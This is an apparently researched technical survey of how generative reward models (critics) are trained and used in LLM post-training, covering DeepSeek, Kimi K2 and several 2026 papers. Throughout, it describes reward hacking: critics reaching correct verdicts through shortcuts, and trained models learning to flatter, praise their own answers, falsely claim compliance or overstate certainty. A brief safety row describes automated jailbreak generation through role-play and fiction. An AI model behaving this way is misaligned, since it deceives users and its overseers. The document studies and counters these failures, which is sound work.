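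The team began with filtered fine-tuning. An existing DeepSeek model wrote three evaluations of each item, and the team dropped the wrong ones, along with any item the model got right all three times. For items the model hardly ever evaluated correctly, the team also tried putting the correct choice in the prompt and asking for another evaluation. This made some difficult items usable, but a model given the correct choice can justify it without checking anything, and the critiques sometimes contained such shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

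In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the critic wrote four evaluations of each item. An evaluation received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labeled best, and −1 otherwise. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of the four evaluations are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct evaluation then gets a weight of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the wrong one becomes much less probable.

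If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the critic learns nothing from the item. Developers therefore look for comparisons of medium difficulty. DeepSeek removed items that a smaller model judged correctly three times out of three. For *RightDiff*, Chen and colleagues kept only comparisons that their critic got right in two to six of eight attempts, and needed only 5,000 for this stage.

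DeepSeek used 237,000 items from internal data and from public sets including UltraFeedback, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K and a version of HelpSteer2. Moonshot describes the same kind of mixture for Kimi K2. Most of the labels in UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K came from AI models, so many of the verdicts that DeepSeek's critic learned to match were probably AI labels.

A model trained only on general instructions averaged 66.1 on the team's main benchmarks. Filtered fine-tuning raised this to 68.8, reinforcement learning without it gave 68.7, and using both gave 69.9. A scalar reward model with the same base and compatible data averaged 68.6, but it beat the written critic on questions with checkable answers, 66.7 to 59.8. An advantage of the written critic is that it can judge the same answers many times from different principles, and adding up the scores from 32 evaluations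 raised its average to 71.0.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

DeepSeek's reward depends only on the scores, so an evaluation full of bad reasoning still earns +1 if it scores the right answer highest. This is rarely a problem in mathematics, because a faulty derivation seldom arrives at the correct number. But a comparison of two answers has only two possible verdicts, so an uninformed guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that roughly 20–30% of strong models' correct verdicts were supported by flawed critiques.

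A simple calculation shows how much luck a respectable accuracy can hide. Suppose a critic works out a share q of its comparisons properly and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

q + (1 − q) / 2

An accuracy of 75% means that q is 0.5, so the critic guesses on half of all comparisons, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

Pure guesses mostly add noise, since lucky and unlucky ones cancel out over many comparisons. Shortcuts that beat chance do more damage. If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons in the training data, a critic that always chooses it gets an average reward of +0.2 without checking any facts. Training also makes the whole rewarded evaluation more probable, including whatever justification the critic gave.

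*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example of two models choosing the same answer for different reasons. A user had asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first never mentioned the name, broke the limit and used hashtags, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose it too but found none of them. It praised the emojis and credited the second answer for stating that its ads were under 100 characters, but did not check whether they were.

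A critic's reasons matter even though training uses only its verdict, because the model in training can change its answers until they satisfy any shortcut the critic relies on. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two critics, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, for example). The team then used each critic to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose in both runs, but the model improved under Qwen3-14B and got markedly worse under RRM-32B.

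On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the explanation that the trained model exploited bad reasoning. However, the comparison cannot isolate the cause, because it covers only two critics, which also differ in size and training.

### Supervising the reasons too

A critic can be trained to imitate the reasons people write, as OpenAI's critique models were in 2022. But a short human comment often leaves out how the person checked the claim. An annotator who notes that an advertisement exceeds 100 characters does not write out the count, so a model that imitates the comment may learn to say that a text is too long without counting its characters.

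The Qwen team scored the critic's reasons against the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3, which GPT-5 had split into checklists of separate, concrete points. During training, a smaller model compared the critic's reasons with the checklist, matching each reason to at most one point so that a vague remark could not count several times. The reward for the reasons was their average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the critic's list.

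Suppose the checklist has four points, and the critic gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29. The team gives the critic this reward only if its verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the critic's verdicts began to contradict its reasoning.

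Rewarding only the verdict made the critic's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other grew from 18% to 62%. With the checklist reward, such reasons almost disappeared, and the verdicts improved too. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, the 14-billion-parameter critic scored 79.1% with the checklist reward and 70.0% without it.

The team then trained a chat model with each of two larger critics. The model trained with the checklist critic scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the one trained with the verdict-only critic scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is better evidence than the one between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, because the two critics differed only in their reward.

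Most datasets don't include human reasons for the rankings, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read each pair with its label and write a reference explanation. Their critic earned a reward only if its verdict was correct and another model found that its reasons covered the main points of the reference. This method works with any labelled pair, but Gemini was given the label before it wrote the explanation, and DeepSeek saw shortcuts under the same condition. Gemini also judged the final test, so its own low rate of bad reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, is weak evidence that its reasons are good.

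Two later papers supervise separate parts of the evaluation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a critic that writes a rubric, compares the two answers on each criterion, and then gives a verdict. A second model, the probe, receives the two answers and one criterion at a time, and judges whether answer A wins, answer B wins or they tie on that criterion. It never receives the critic's overall verdict.

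If the critic awards all five of its criteria to A, and the probe agrees on only two, that part of the reward is 0.4. A critic that picks a winner first and then judges every criterion in its favor loses reward, even when the winner is correct. To improve the choice of criteria, the team also gives the critic a reference rubric during training and has it reassess the evaluation it wrote. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the evaluation that the rubric makes more probable. The finished critic works without the rubric or the probe.

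*RightDiff* tackles the same problem earlier, when a larger model writes the example evaluations. That model has to write the rubric from its list of differences, without seeing the full answers, so it has less opportunity to invent criteria that favour one answer. It sees the full answers again when it grades them. Chen and colleagues use the label only at the end, to discard evaluations that reached the wrong verdict. In reinforcement learning, they limit how many differences can earn a reward. Without that limit, the critic listed about eight per pair instead of three.

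All four teams tested what happens to the reasons when reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict:

| Critic | What the team measured on HelpSteer3 | Before reinforcement learning | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human reasons the critic also gave (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| R-Align, 14 billion parameters | Correct verdicts with bad reasons (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
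| STEP-GRM | Correct verdicts on single criteria (higher is better) | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| RightDiff | Correct verdicts with bad reasons (lower is better) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

The rows use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row. In every row, rewarding the verdict alone made the reasoning worse, even though accuracy usually rose. For example, STEP-GRM's accuracy went from 72.8% to 74.9% with the verdict reward, and to 76.7% with the full method. The effect is not universal, since the share of bad reasons on HelpSteer3 fell slightly under the verdict reward in the 8-billion-parameter version of R-Align, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

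The four rows of evidence are also less independent than they appear. STEP-GRM and RightDiff share a first author and the same pool of training pairs, all four teams trained Qwen models, and a language model judged whether the reasons were good in every case. Matching a reference is also not quite the same as reasoning well, because a critic gets no credit for finding a real flaw the annotators missed. Even the strongest models recovered only about 40% of the human points in the Qwen team's test. One annotator would probably also miss many points on another's list, so the highest realistic score is likely well below 100%.

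The gains from human reasons may not transfer well to other kinds of task. On creative writing, with different annotators, the Qwen team's critic's share of human points rose only from 23.9% before training to 25.3% after. The verdict-only version fell to 16.8%, so on unfamiliar tasks the checklist mainly prevented a decline.

### Choosing a method for the data at hand

Filtered fine-tuning is the natural choice when the developer has a few thousand ranked answers and no written reasons. Rankings of three or more answers are preferable to pairs because an evaluation is less likely to match them by luck. The developer can easily make the filter stricter by requiring the same verdict in both answer orders. Reading a sample of the surviving evaluations is also worthwhile, since the filter checks only their conclusions.

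Reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile with tens of thousands of labelled pairs, preferably after a round of filtered fine-tuning. In DeepSeek's results, each method worked alone, but combining them worked best. The developer should first run the critic several times on each pair and keep the pairs it judges correctly only some of the time. The developer should also check the pairs it always gets wrong, because some will be mislabelled.

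Rewarding only the critic's verdict is hard to recommend if the critic will later train a model without human labels, because that model will have many chances to exploit the critic's shortcuts. If the data has no human-written reasons, model-written references are a reasonable substitute. It is safer to hide the label while the model writes them, as in *RightDiff*, and then use the label to discard references with wrong verdicts. However, some difficult pairs will never get a reference this way.

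Human reasons are most useful where models judge poorly or where the developer's standards differ from common taste, because model-written references tend to repeat the model's own judgments. The public HelpSteer3 dataset already includes human reasons for general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. For in-house data, Wang and colleagues argue that collecting reasons adds little work if annotators already explain their choices as a quality check. The annotators then only need to write each reason as a separate point with concrete evidence, such as "the answer omits the product name".

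If the budget covers reasons for only a few hundred pairs, those reasons are probably more useful as a test set than as training data. In most of these experiments, accuracy rose while the reasoning got worse, so a developer who tracks only held-out agreement would see the improvement and miss the decline.

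## Running the critic on the model's own answers

A critic trained on ranked human answers can then judge the model's new answers. Yuan and colleagues did this in two rounds, each time training the model on a stored batch of its own judgments. Moonshot AI used the same idea in Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, where each batch of judgments updates the model before it writes the next batch of answers.

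Here, "without human labels" means only that no person decides which of the model's answers is better. People still write criteria, choose many of the prompts and decide which version of the model to keep.

### Kimi K2's loop

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes two training stages after pretraining. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used its mixture of open-source and in-house preference data to give the model a basic ability to judge. Moonshot does not explain how it turned preference pairs into text for the model to imitate. One way would be to use model-written evaluations that agree with the labels, like those Yuan and colleagues used.

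The second stage is reinforcement learning on two kinds of task at once. Mechanical checks supply the rewards for mathematics, logic puzzles and code, while the critic handles creative writing and open-ended questions. The loop has five steps:

1. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
2. K2, now acting as the critic, compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
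3. The ranking determines a reward for each answer.
4. The optimiser makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.
5. Meanwhile, K2's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards supply training data that updates the critic.

Moonshot refers to a "K2 actor" and a "K2 critic" and describes updating the critic as a separate process, so it is unclear whether the two share weights or only started from the same model. If they share weights, every training step that changes how the model writes also changes how it judges, even if that step involves no judging.

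### The rubrics

The critic uses three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from an assistant in general. "Clarity and Relevance" calls for a succinct answer that fully meets the user's intent, and if the user wants the assistant to choose, the response "should clearly offer a single, well-defined answer". "Conversational Fluency and Engagement" covers natural dialogue, including a suitable tone and sparing use of follow-up questions. "Objective and Grounded Interaction" penalizes "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise" and comments on how odd the question is.

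The prescriptive rubrics are bans that Moonshot wrote to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without giving better answers. One reads, "Responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question". The other bans any "sentence or clause that explains why the response is good". Without this second ban, the critic might favor an answer because it ends with "This covers everything you asked for", and a model trained on the critic's rankings could easily learn to add such a line. Moonshot adds a similar check to its instruction-following tasks to catch answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

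Moonshot's data team wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its "internal priors". A ranking therefore reflects both the rubrics and whatever preferences the critic learned from pretraining and the seed data, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each contributes.

Moonshot acknowledges that this system may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this to prescriptive rules that penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to core rubrics that reward decisive recommendations. The two bans in the appendix do not mention hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies them broadly. Either way, the model may learn to overstate its certainty when the answer depends on the circumstances.

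### From comparisons to rewards

Moonshot does not specify how it converts a ranking into a numerical reward. The invented example below assumes that an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues used a similar count of wins in *RRC*.

A user asks whether to take the night train or the morning flight to a wedding in Vienna, and the model writes four answers:

- A recommends the train and gives the main reason in two sentences.
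- B recommends the train but adds a long list of packing tips.
- C describes the advantages of both and never chooses.
- D opens with "What a lovely question!" and then recommends the train.

Four answers make six pairs. Suppose the critic prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D because D breaks a mandatory rule. The mean reward is then 0.5.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Reward | Reward minus mean | Target change in probability (τ = 1) |
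|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | × 1.65 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | × 1.18 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | × 0.85 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | × 0.61 |

The last column follows from K2's training objective. The loss for each answer is

[r − r̄ − τ ln(p_new / p_old)]²

Here r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the mean reward for the prompt. p_old is the answer's probability under the previous version of the model, and p_new is its probability under the version in training. The loss is zero when ln(p_new / p_old) equals (r − r̄) / τ. With τ set to 1, the target for A is e^0.5, or 1.65, times the old probability. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its previous version, so at τ = 2 the target for A is 1.28 times the old probability. Training usually moves the probabilities only part of the way to these targets, because the same weights also determine the answers to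 many other prompts.

Comparing every pair gives some protection against random mistakes. If the critic wrongly prefers D to A once, A's reward falls to 0.67 and D's rises to 0.33, so A still becomes more probable and D less probable, but by smaller amounts. Comparing every pair doesn't protect against consistent mistakes. If the critic always preferred answers that open with a compliment, D would win all three of its comparisons, and the optimiser would train the model to flatter.

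This protection requires K(K − 1) / 2 comparisons for a set of K answers, so 8 answers need 28 comparisons and 16 need 120. Running each comparison in both orders catches verdicts that depend on which answer comes first, but doubles those numbers.

These rewards also don't measure absolute quality. Four terrible answers would receive the same four rewards as four excellent ones, provided the critic could rank them. The average reward stays at 0.5 throughout training, so a developer could not tell from the rewards alone whether the writing had improved.

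Moonshot sets a maximum answer length for each type of task, then cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed it. This limits the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues saw, without relying on the critic to detect padding.

### Updating the critic with verifiable rewards

As training continues, the model's answers diverge from those in the seed data. Meta dealt with this by collecting new human comparisons before each round of tuning Llama 2. Moonshot instead updates K2's critic on the model's latest attempts at tasks that a program can check.

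Moonshot doesn't describe this update in detail. The simplest version would take two recent attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong, and reward the critic for picking the right one. For the sum of all primes below 20, one attempt might get 77, while another counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. The program that checks the answers would label the pair with almost no extra work, and both attempts would come from the current model.

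In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot argues that the checkable tasks help the critic estimate rewards that no program can compute. If Moonshot is right, practice on problems like the primes will also make the critic better at choosing between two short stories.

Practice on checkable tasks may help the critic judge open-ended answers, since many of them contain dates, quotations or arithmetic in which it could become better at finding errors. The update also exposes the critic to the way the model currently writes. If the model starts to phrase weak arguments confidently, it will probably phrase some of its wrong mathematical solutions confidently too, and the critic will lose reward whenever it mistakes one for a correct solution.

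But a program that checks sums cannot help the critic judge matters of taste, such as whether a condolence letter is too formal or a joke is funny. The update might do harm if it teaches the critic to look for one correct answer where several would do. It is also unlikely to remove the bias towards confident answers. The checker accepts 77 whether the model sounds sure or doubtful, so the critic does not learn to value well-judged uncertainty.

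Earlier results suggest that a critic's skills do not all improve together. DeepSeek's 2025 critic beat a scalar model on average but not on checkable questions, and the Qwen team's critic improved far more on general tasks than on creative writing. Neither team trained a critic on checkable tasks and then tested its taste, so these results are only indirect evidence against broad transfer between skills.

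Kimi K2 performed well on open-ended tests. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard v2.0, which a language model judges, it had a win rate of 85.0%. The next best of the six other models in Moonshot's comparison had 72.8%. In July 2025 it also ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes. These results show that the training as a whole worked, but not how much the critic updates contributed, because K2 also differed from its rivals in pretraining, fine-tuning data and much else.

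An ablation, in which the developer removes one component and repeats the training, could show whether updating the critic on verifiable tasks improves its judgment of subjective answers. Moonshot's account of the critic does not include one. A suitable test would start two runs from the same fine-tuned model, freeze the critic in one and update it in the other. Both critics would judge the same late-training answers to purely subjective prompts, and people who had not seen the verdicts would label the same answers. If the critics disagreed with each other on 15% of 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies would be about 2.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a useful gain but not a slight one.

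### Checking the parts that can be checked

A developer can also rely less on the critic's training transferring to the model's own answers by checking some criteria mechanically. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into separate criteria and uses a mechanical check wherever a criterion allows it. The work, done at Huawei, covers questions about images, where the final answer may be checkable even though parts of the reasoning are not.

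For a checkable criterion, such as a time that the answer must state, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The prompt leaves out the correct value so that the model can't copy it instead of finding it in the answer. For criteria that need interpretation, the same model judges the answer and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The model does not see the image, so it cannot work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never stated it.

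Some criteria are essential, and an answer that fails any of them gets zero reward, however well it does on the rest. K2's critic has more freedom to let strength on one rubric make up for weakness on another, which suits essays better than factual questions.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer. Their method produced modest gains with all three training sets, raising the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1, and from 77.4 to 78.2.

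The team also trained its judge with reinforcement learning before using it. Several frontier models scored each sampled answer, and the median score for each criterion became the label. The judge reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria in a held-out test. Since its training labels came from models, it probably learned those models' standards more than any person's. The team trained the judge on both checkable and uncheckable criteria, so the experiment cannot show whether training on the checkable ones improves judgment on the others.

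The general idea would still be useful in a loop like K2's. A program can catch many opening compliments with a list of common phrases, and it can count words exactly. The critic would then have fewer rules to misapply. But the program would miss unusual compliments, so a developer would probably need to keep the written rule as well.

### DeepSeek-V4's critic

DeepSeek went further than Moonshot in combining the answering model and the critic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models on tasks that are hard to verify, such as those without a test or a known answer, with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The same network writes the answers and evaluates them. Reinforcement learning trains both abilities together, whereas Moonshot mentions reinforcement learning only for K2's answers and does not name the method that updates its critic.

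DeepSeek does not specify how it tells good judgments from bad ones when training V4 to judge. It may reward verdicts that match a label, as it did with its 2025 critic. The company claims that its approach achieves "superior performance with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

This claim is hard to assess. "Minimal" could mean a few hundred annotations or tens of thousands. Even if there were few human annotations, DeepSeek's 2025 critic probably also relied on a large number of AI labels. "Superior" implies a comparison, but DeepSeek does not show how this critic compares with a scalar reward model, or how smaller sets of human annotations compare with larger ones.

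Moonshot's account of its critic has the same gaps. Neither company gives the size of the dataset that taught its model to judge, the share of labels that came from people, or an ablation of the critic. Their reports are good evidence that major developers now train large models this way, but they provide little evidence about how few human labels would be enough.

The two loops also differ in how the critic affects the finished model. K2 learns from verifiable and critic-based rewards in one joint run. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the specialists.

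This last stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for the previous version. The critic therefore shapes the final model indirectly, through the specialists it helped train. If a specialist learned to flatter, the final model could copy that behavior, because imitation doesn't involve judging the specialist's answers again.

Separate training may also limit the transfer that Moonshot hopes for. When a mathematics specialist gets better at finding errors, a specialist in another field does not benefit unless it is also trained on checkable tasks. DeepSeek does not describe how it mixed checkable and subjective tasks within each specialist, so this is only a possible weakness.

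### The critic in later Kimi models

Moonshot kept the approach after K2 and extended it to more kinds of work. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), generative reward models now judge coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as chat. They supplement the mechanical checks, so a coding agent might earn one reward for passing the tests and another for following the user's instructions closely. The reward models also judge whether the level of detail is right and the visual quality of what the agent makes.

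Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts, so that the model cannot adapt to the weaknesses of just one. This should help when the rubrics have different gaps. It will help less with a bias in the critic itself, such as a bias toward long answers, because that affects its judgments under every rubric.

The K2.5 report's description of these reward models does not mention updating them on verifiable tasks. Moonshot may have continued the practice anyway, since the report presents the new critics as an extension of K2's. Moonshot used the older Kimi K2, rather than the model in training, to check answers to artificial visual puzzles. For the much larger successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot lists reinforcement learning across "general, agentic, and coding domains" among the highlights of post-training. General tasks usually need some kind of critic, but this summary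 does not identify one.

### What people still decide

People made many decisions that affected K2 after the seed stage of its training, or prepared material for it. Most of these decisions apply to many answers at once.

| Part of K2's training | What people supplied | What ran automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Judging open-ended answers | Moonshot's general rubrics and its data team's rubrics for particular instructions | Comparing and ranking the answers |
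| Prompts and problems | Expert-written instructions and expert-annotated problems, alongside public datasets | Writing further instructions and selecting problems of medium difficulty |
| Code | Human-written unit tests for some problems | Running the tests |
| Safety | Starting prompts for risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination | Writing disguised attacks, answering them and deciding whether they succeeded |
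| Preserving earlier skills | Hand-selected examples of high quality | Training on them during reinforcement learning |
| Final safety tests | Several rounds of manual review | Generating the adversarial prompts |

In the safety row, one model rewrites the starting prompts as role-play, fiction or academic discussion, a second responds, and a third decides whether the attack worked. This can produce far more test cases than people could write, but people's choice of starting prompts can limit which risks are covered. If nobody includes a starting prompt about stalking, for example, the process may never test for that risk, however many variations it generates.

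Choosing which version of the model to keep also usually depends on people. Yu and colleagues saved a version every 100 steps during 1,000 steps of training and reported the one with the highest average on their 15 benchmarks. They used the same benchmarks for the selection and the final result, so the scores for both methods they compared are probably slightly too high. Even if a script selects the version, people chose the benchmarks and wrote or checked the answers to many of them.

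A single rubric can have more influence than thousands of labels. One wrong label in a seed set of 50,000 pairs hardly changes the critic, but removing the ban on opening compliments could change the ranking for every prompt where the model produces such a compliment. In the Vienna example, D would no longer lose automatically, and might rank above B and C because it gives a clear recommendation without the packing tips.

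A developer who wants to report how much human input a loop used should count the human labels and also keep a dated record of changes to the rubrics, prompts and selection tests. If someone rewrites a rubric halfway through training after noticing that the model flatters people, the critic will apply that new human judgment to every later answer, even though no one has added a preference label.

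## How many human labels the critic needs

Developers have trained capable critics with anywhere from no new human labels to roughly 100,000. Published results don't support any single proportion of human labels, and most of the percentages developers quote can't be compared because each measures something different.

The human share of the self-rewarding model's training data depends on which labels are counted. Yuan and colleagues gave the model 1,630 judging examples that agreed with human rankings, and it then labelled 10,906 preference pairs over two rounds. The human-checked examples are 13% of that total (1,630 of 12,536). Adding the 3,200 human answers used for instruction training raises the share to 31% (4,830 of 15,736). Including the human comparisons used to train Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the new prompts, would raise it to about 99%.

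The percentage of labels that come from humans also depends on the number of AI labels, which a developer can easily change. Another 10,000 self-labelled pairs would have cut the human share from 13% to 7% without reducing the work people did. The number of human labels is therefore more informative than their share, provided the developer also describes what people labelled and what the starting model had already learned.

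Skywork-Reward-V2 reports that 1.8% of its curated data was enough to train a strong reward model. That figure is not the share labelled by people, which was probably about 0.4% of the pairs. DeepSeek gives no number for the "minimal" annotations behind V4.

### A critic with no new human labels

Developers can train a judge on pairs of answers where the way a model produced them shows which one is better. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, had a model answer a user's question normally, then write a similar question and a good answer to that one. As a reply to the original question, the second answer should be worse. For the question about autumn leaves, the second question might be why leaves are green in summer. A good answer about chlorophyll would read well but wouldn't explain why leaves turn red.

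A team at Meta started with 20,582 reasoning questions from real users. For each pair of answers, a judge wrote 15 evaluations. The team kept one that reached the expected verdict, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on the evaluations they kept, had the improved judge write a new set, and fine-tuned the original model again on those. They did this five times.

For comparison, they trained the same starting model as a judge on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human annotations. The scores below are percentages of correct verdicts on RewardBench.

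| Category | Starting model | Five rounds, no preference labels | HelpSteer2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 86.7 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | 85.6 |

The judge trained without preference labels scored higher overall, mainly because of Chat Hard. Some pairs in that category have a worse answer that responds to a subtly different instruction, and the team built the judge's training pairs in almost exactly the same way. The judge trained on human labels averaged higher across the other three categories, 90.8 to 89.7. NVIDIA also got a higher overall score from HelpSteer2, 88.8, by training a scalar reward model on it.

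The gains were smaller on tests of agreement with people. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes, agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, after dipping to 77.5% a round earlier. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, it rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Training on constructed pairs clearly improved the judge, but the 13-point gain on RewardBench overstates how much closer it came to human preferences.

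The judge's training used no new human labels, but it started from Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. That tuning helps explain why the model agreed with the MT-Bench voters on 77.8% of pairs before this training began. A developer who starts from a raw pretrained model would not benefit from human labels that someone else had already paid for.

### Human explanations on a fifth of the pairs

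A developer can also ask annotators to explain their verdict on each pair. While developing RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tested how much these explanations help a model check a critic's reasons. They collected 49 model-written critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs and marked each as sound or unsound. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques directly, it agreed with the marks on 24 of the 49, about what random guessing would achieve. When it instead compared each critique's main points with the annotator's explanation, it agreed on 42. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. The sample is tiny, but the difference for the cheaper model is too large to be luck.

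RM-NLHF turns this comparison into a reward. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main points overlap enough with those in the human explanation. For pairs without human explanations, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward. MetaRM keeps training alongside the critic because the critic's writing changes as it learns. They report that this works about as well as having human explanations for every pair.

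*EnGRICH* (2026) uses the explanations differently. Li and colleagues train a helper to work out what an evaluation of a particular pair should mention. The helper has two parts, and both are needed only during training:

1. A rubric generator reads the question and both answers, then writes up to five specific points, such as "Response B gets the multiplication wrong".
2. A verifier checks the critic's evaluation against each point and marks it as matched, missing or incorrect.

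If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the evaluation's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If an evaluation matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 6 / 9, or 0.67. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one, so the critic gains nothing by inventing claims. The critic's reward is 1 plus half the score if its verdict is correct, in this case 1.33, and 0 if the verdict is wrong, whatever reasons it gives.

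When the critic judges a pair wrongly on every attempt, it revises one attempt using the rubric and the verifier's marks, without seeing the correct label. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed attempt in the training batch, so the hard pair can still be used for training.

To train the rubric generator, the team used a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn human explanations from HelpSteer3 into example rubrics. The generator then continued training on pairs without explanations, where it received a higher reward when evaluations with correct verdicts scored higher under its rubric than those with wrong verdicts.

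The training set had 60,000 pairs, all of which kept their preference labels. The 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, 20% of the set, also came with human explanations. People decided more than 20% of the labels, because the set also includes 3,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 6,000 creative-writing pairs with preferences derived from Reddit, and 4,000 safety pairs adapted from HH-RLHF. If the adapted pairs kept their original labels, people decided about 25,000 of the 60,000 labels, or 42%.

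Li and colleagues compared several ways of training on this data. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Human explanations used | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for the verdict only | None | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 12,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 12,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The same 12,000 explanations added about three points with one method and almost nothing with the other. Li and colleagues ran RM-NLHF with their own settings, so its developers might have got better results. Even so, how much a given number of explanations helps depends on how the critic learns from them.

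Most of EnGRICH's gain came from pairs without human explanations. When the team used the helper only on the 12,000 explained pairs and rewarded only the verdict on the rest, the average fell to 67.2 for Qwen and 67.4 for Gemma, which is no better than Gemma scored when trained on verdicts alone.

The team also varied the number of human explanations, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. With more explanations, the critic became more accurate and the quality of its reasons and rubrics improved. Even small sets helped. The verifier, however, was accurate without any human explanations and hardly improved with more. Human explanations apparently help models more with deciding what matters in an answer than with checking whether an evaluation mentions it.

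Since the labels never changed, this experiment measures the value of explanations and can't show how few labels would have been enough. Another comparison in the paper comes closer, because the Qwen team's checklist reward can only use pairs with human explanations. Trained on those 12,000 pairs alone, the Qwen critic scored 65.9, the same as when it was trained on the verdicts of all 60,000. The Gemma critic scored 66.6, compared with 67.4 using all the verdicts. This suggests that a fifth of the pairs can train a critic nearly as well if people explain their choices. The comparison doesn't prove this, because no run used those 12,000 pairs without the explanations, and HelpSteer3's carefully supervised labels may be better than the rest.

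Training with the better critic also produced a better chat model. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on creative writing rose from 15.2% to 21.4% with the EnGRICH critic and to 19.2% with the verdict-only critic. On a test of following precise instructions, its score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with EnGRICH but fell to 83.7% with the verdict-only critic.

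### Spending a small budget on the right pairs

Annotators waste much of their time on pairs that a model would have labelled correctly. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to send annotators only the pairs that a model had probably mislabelled. They used two public sets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

GPT-4o first labels every pair. A scalar reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the team subtracts the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it preferred. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern in the data, so it is probably right. If the gap is near zero or negative, the label may be wrong.

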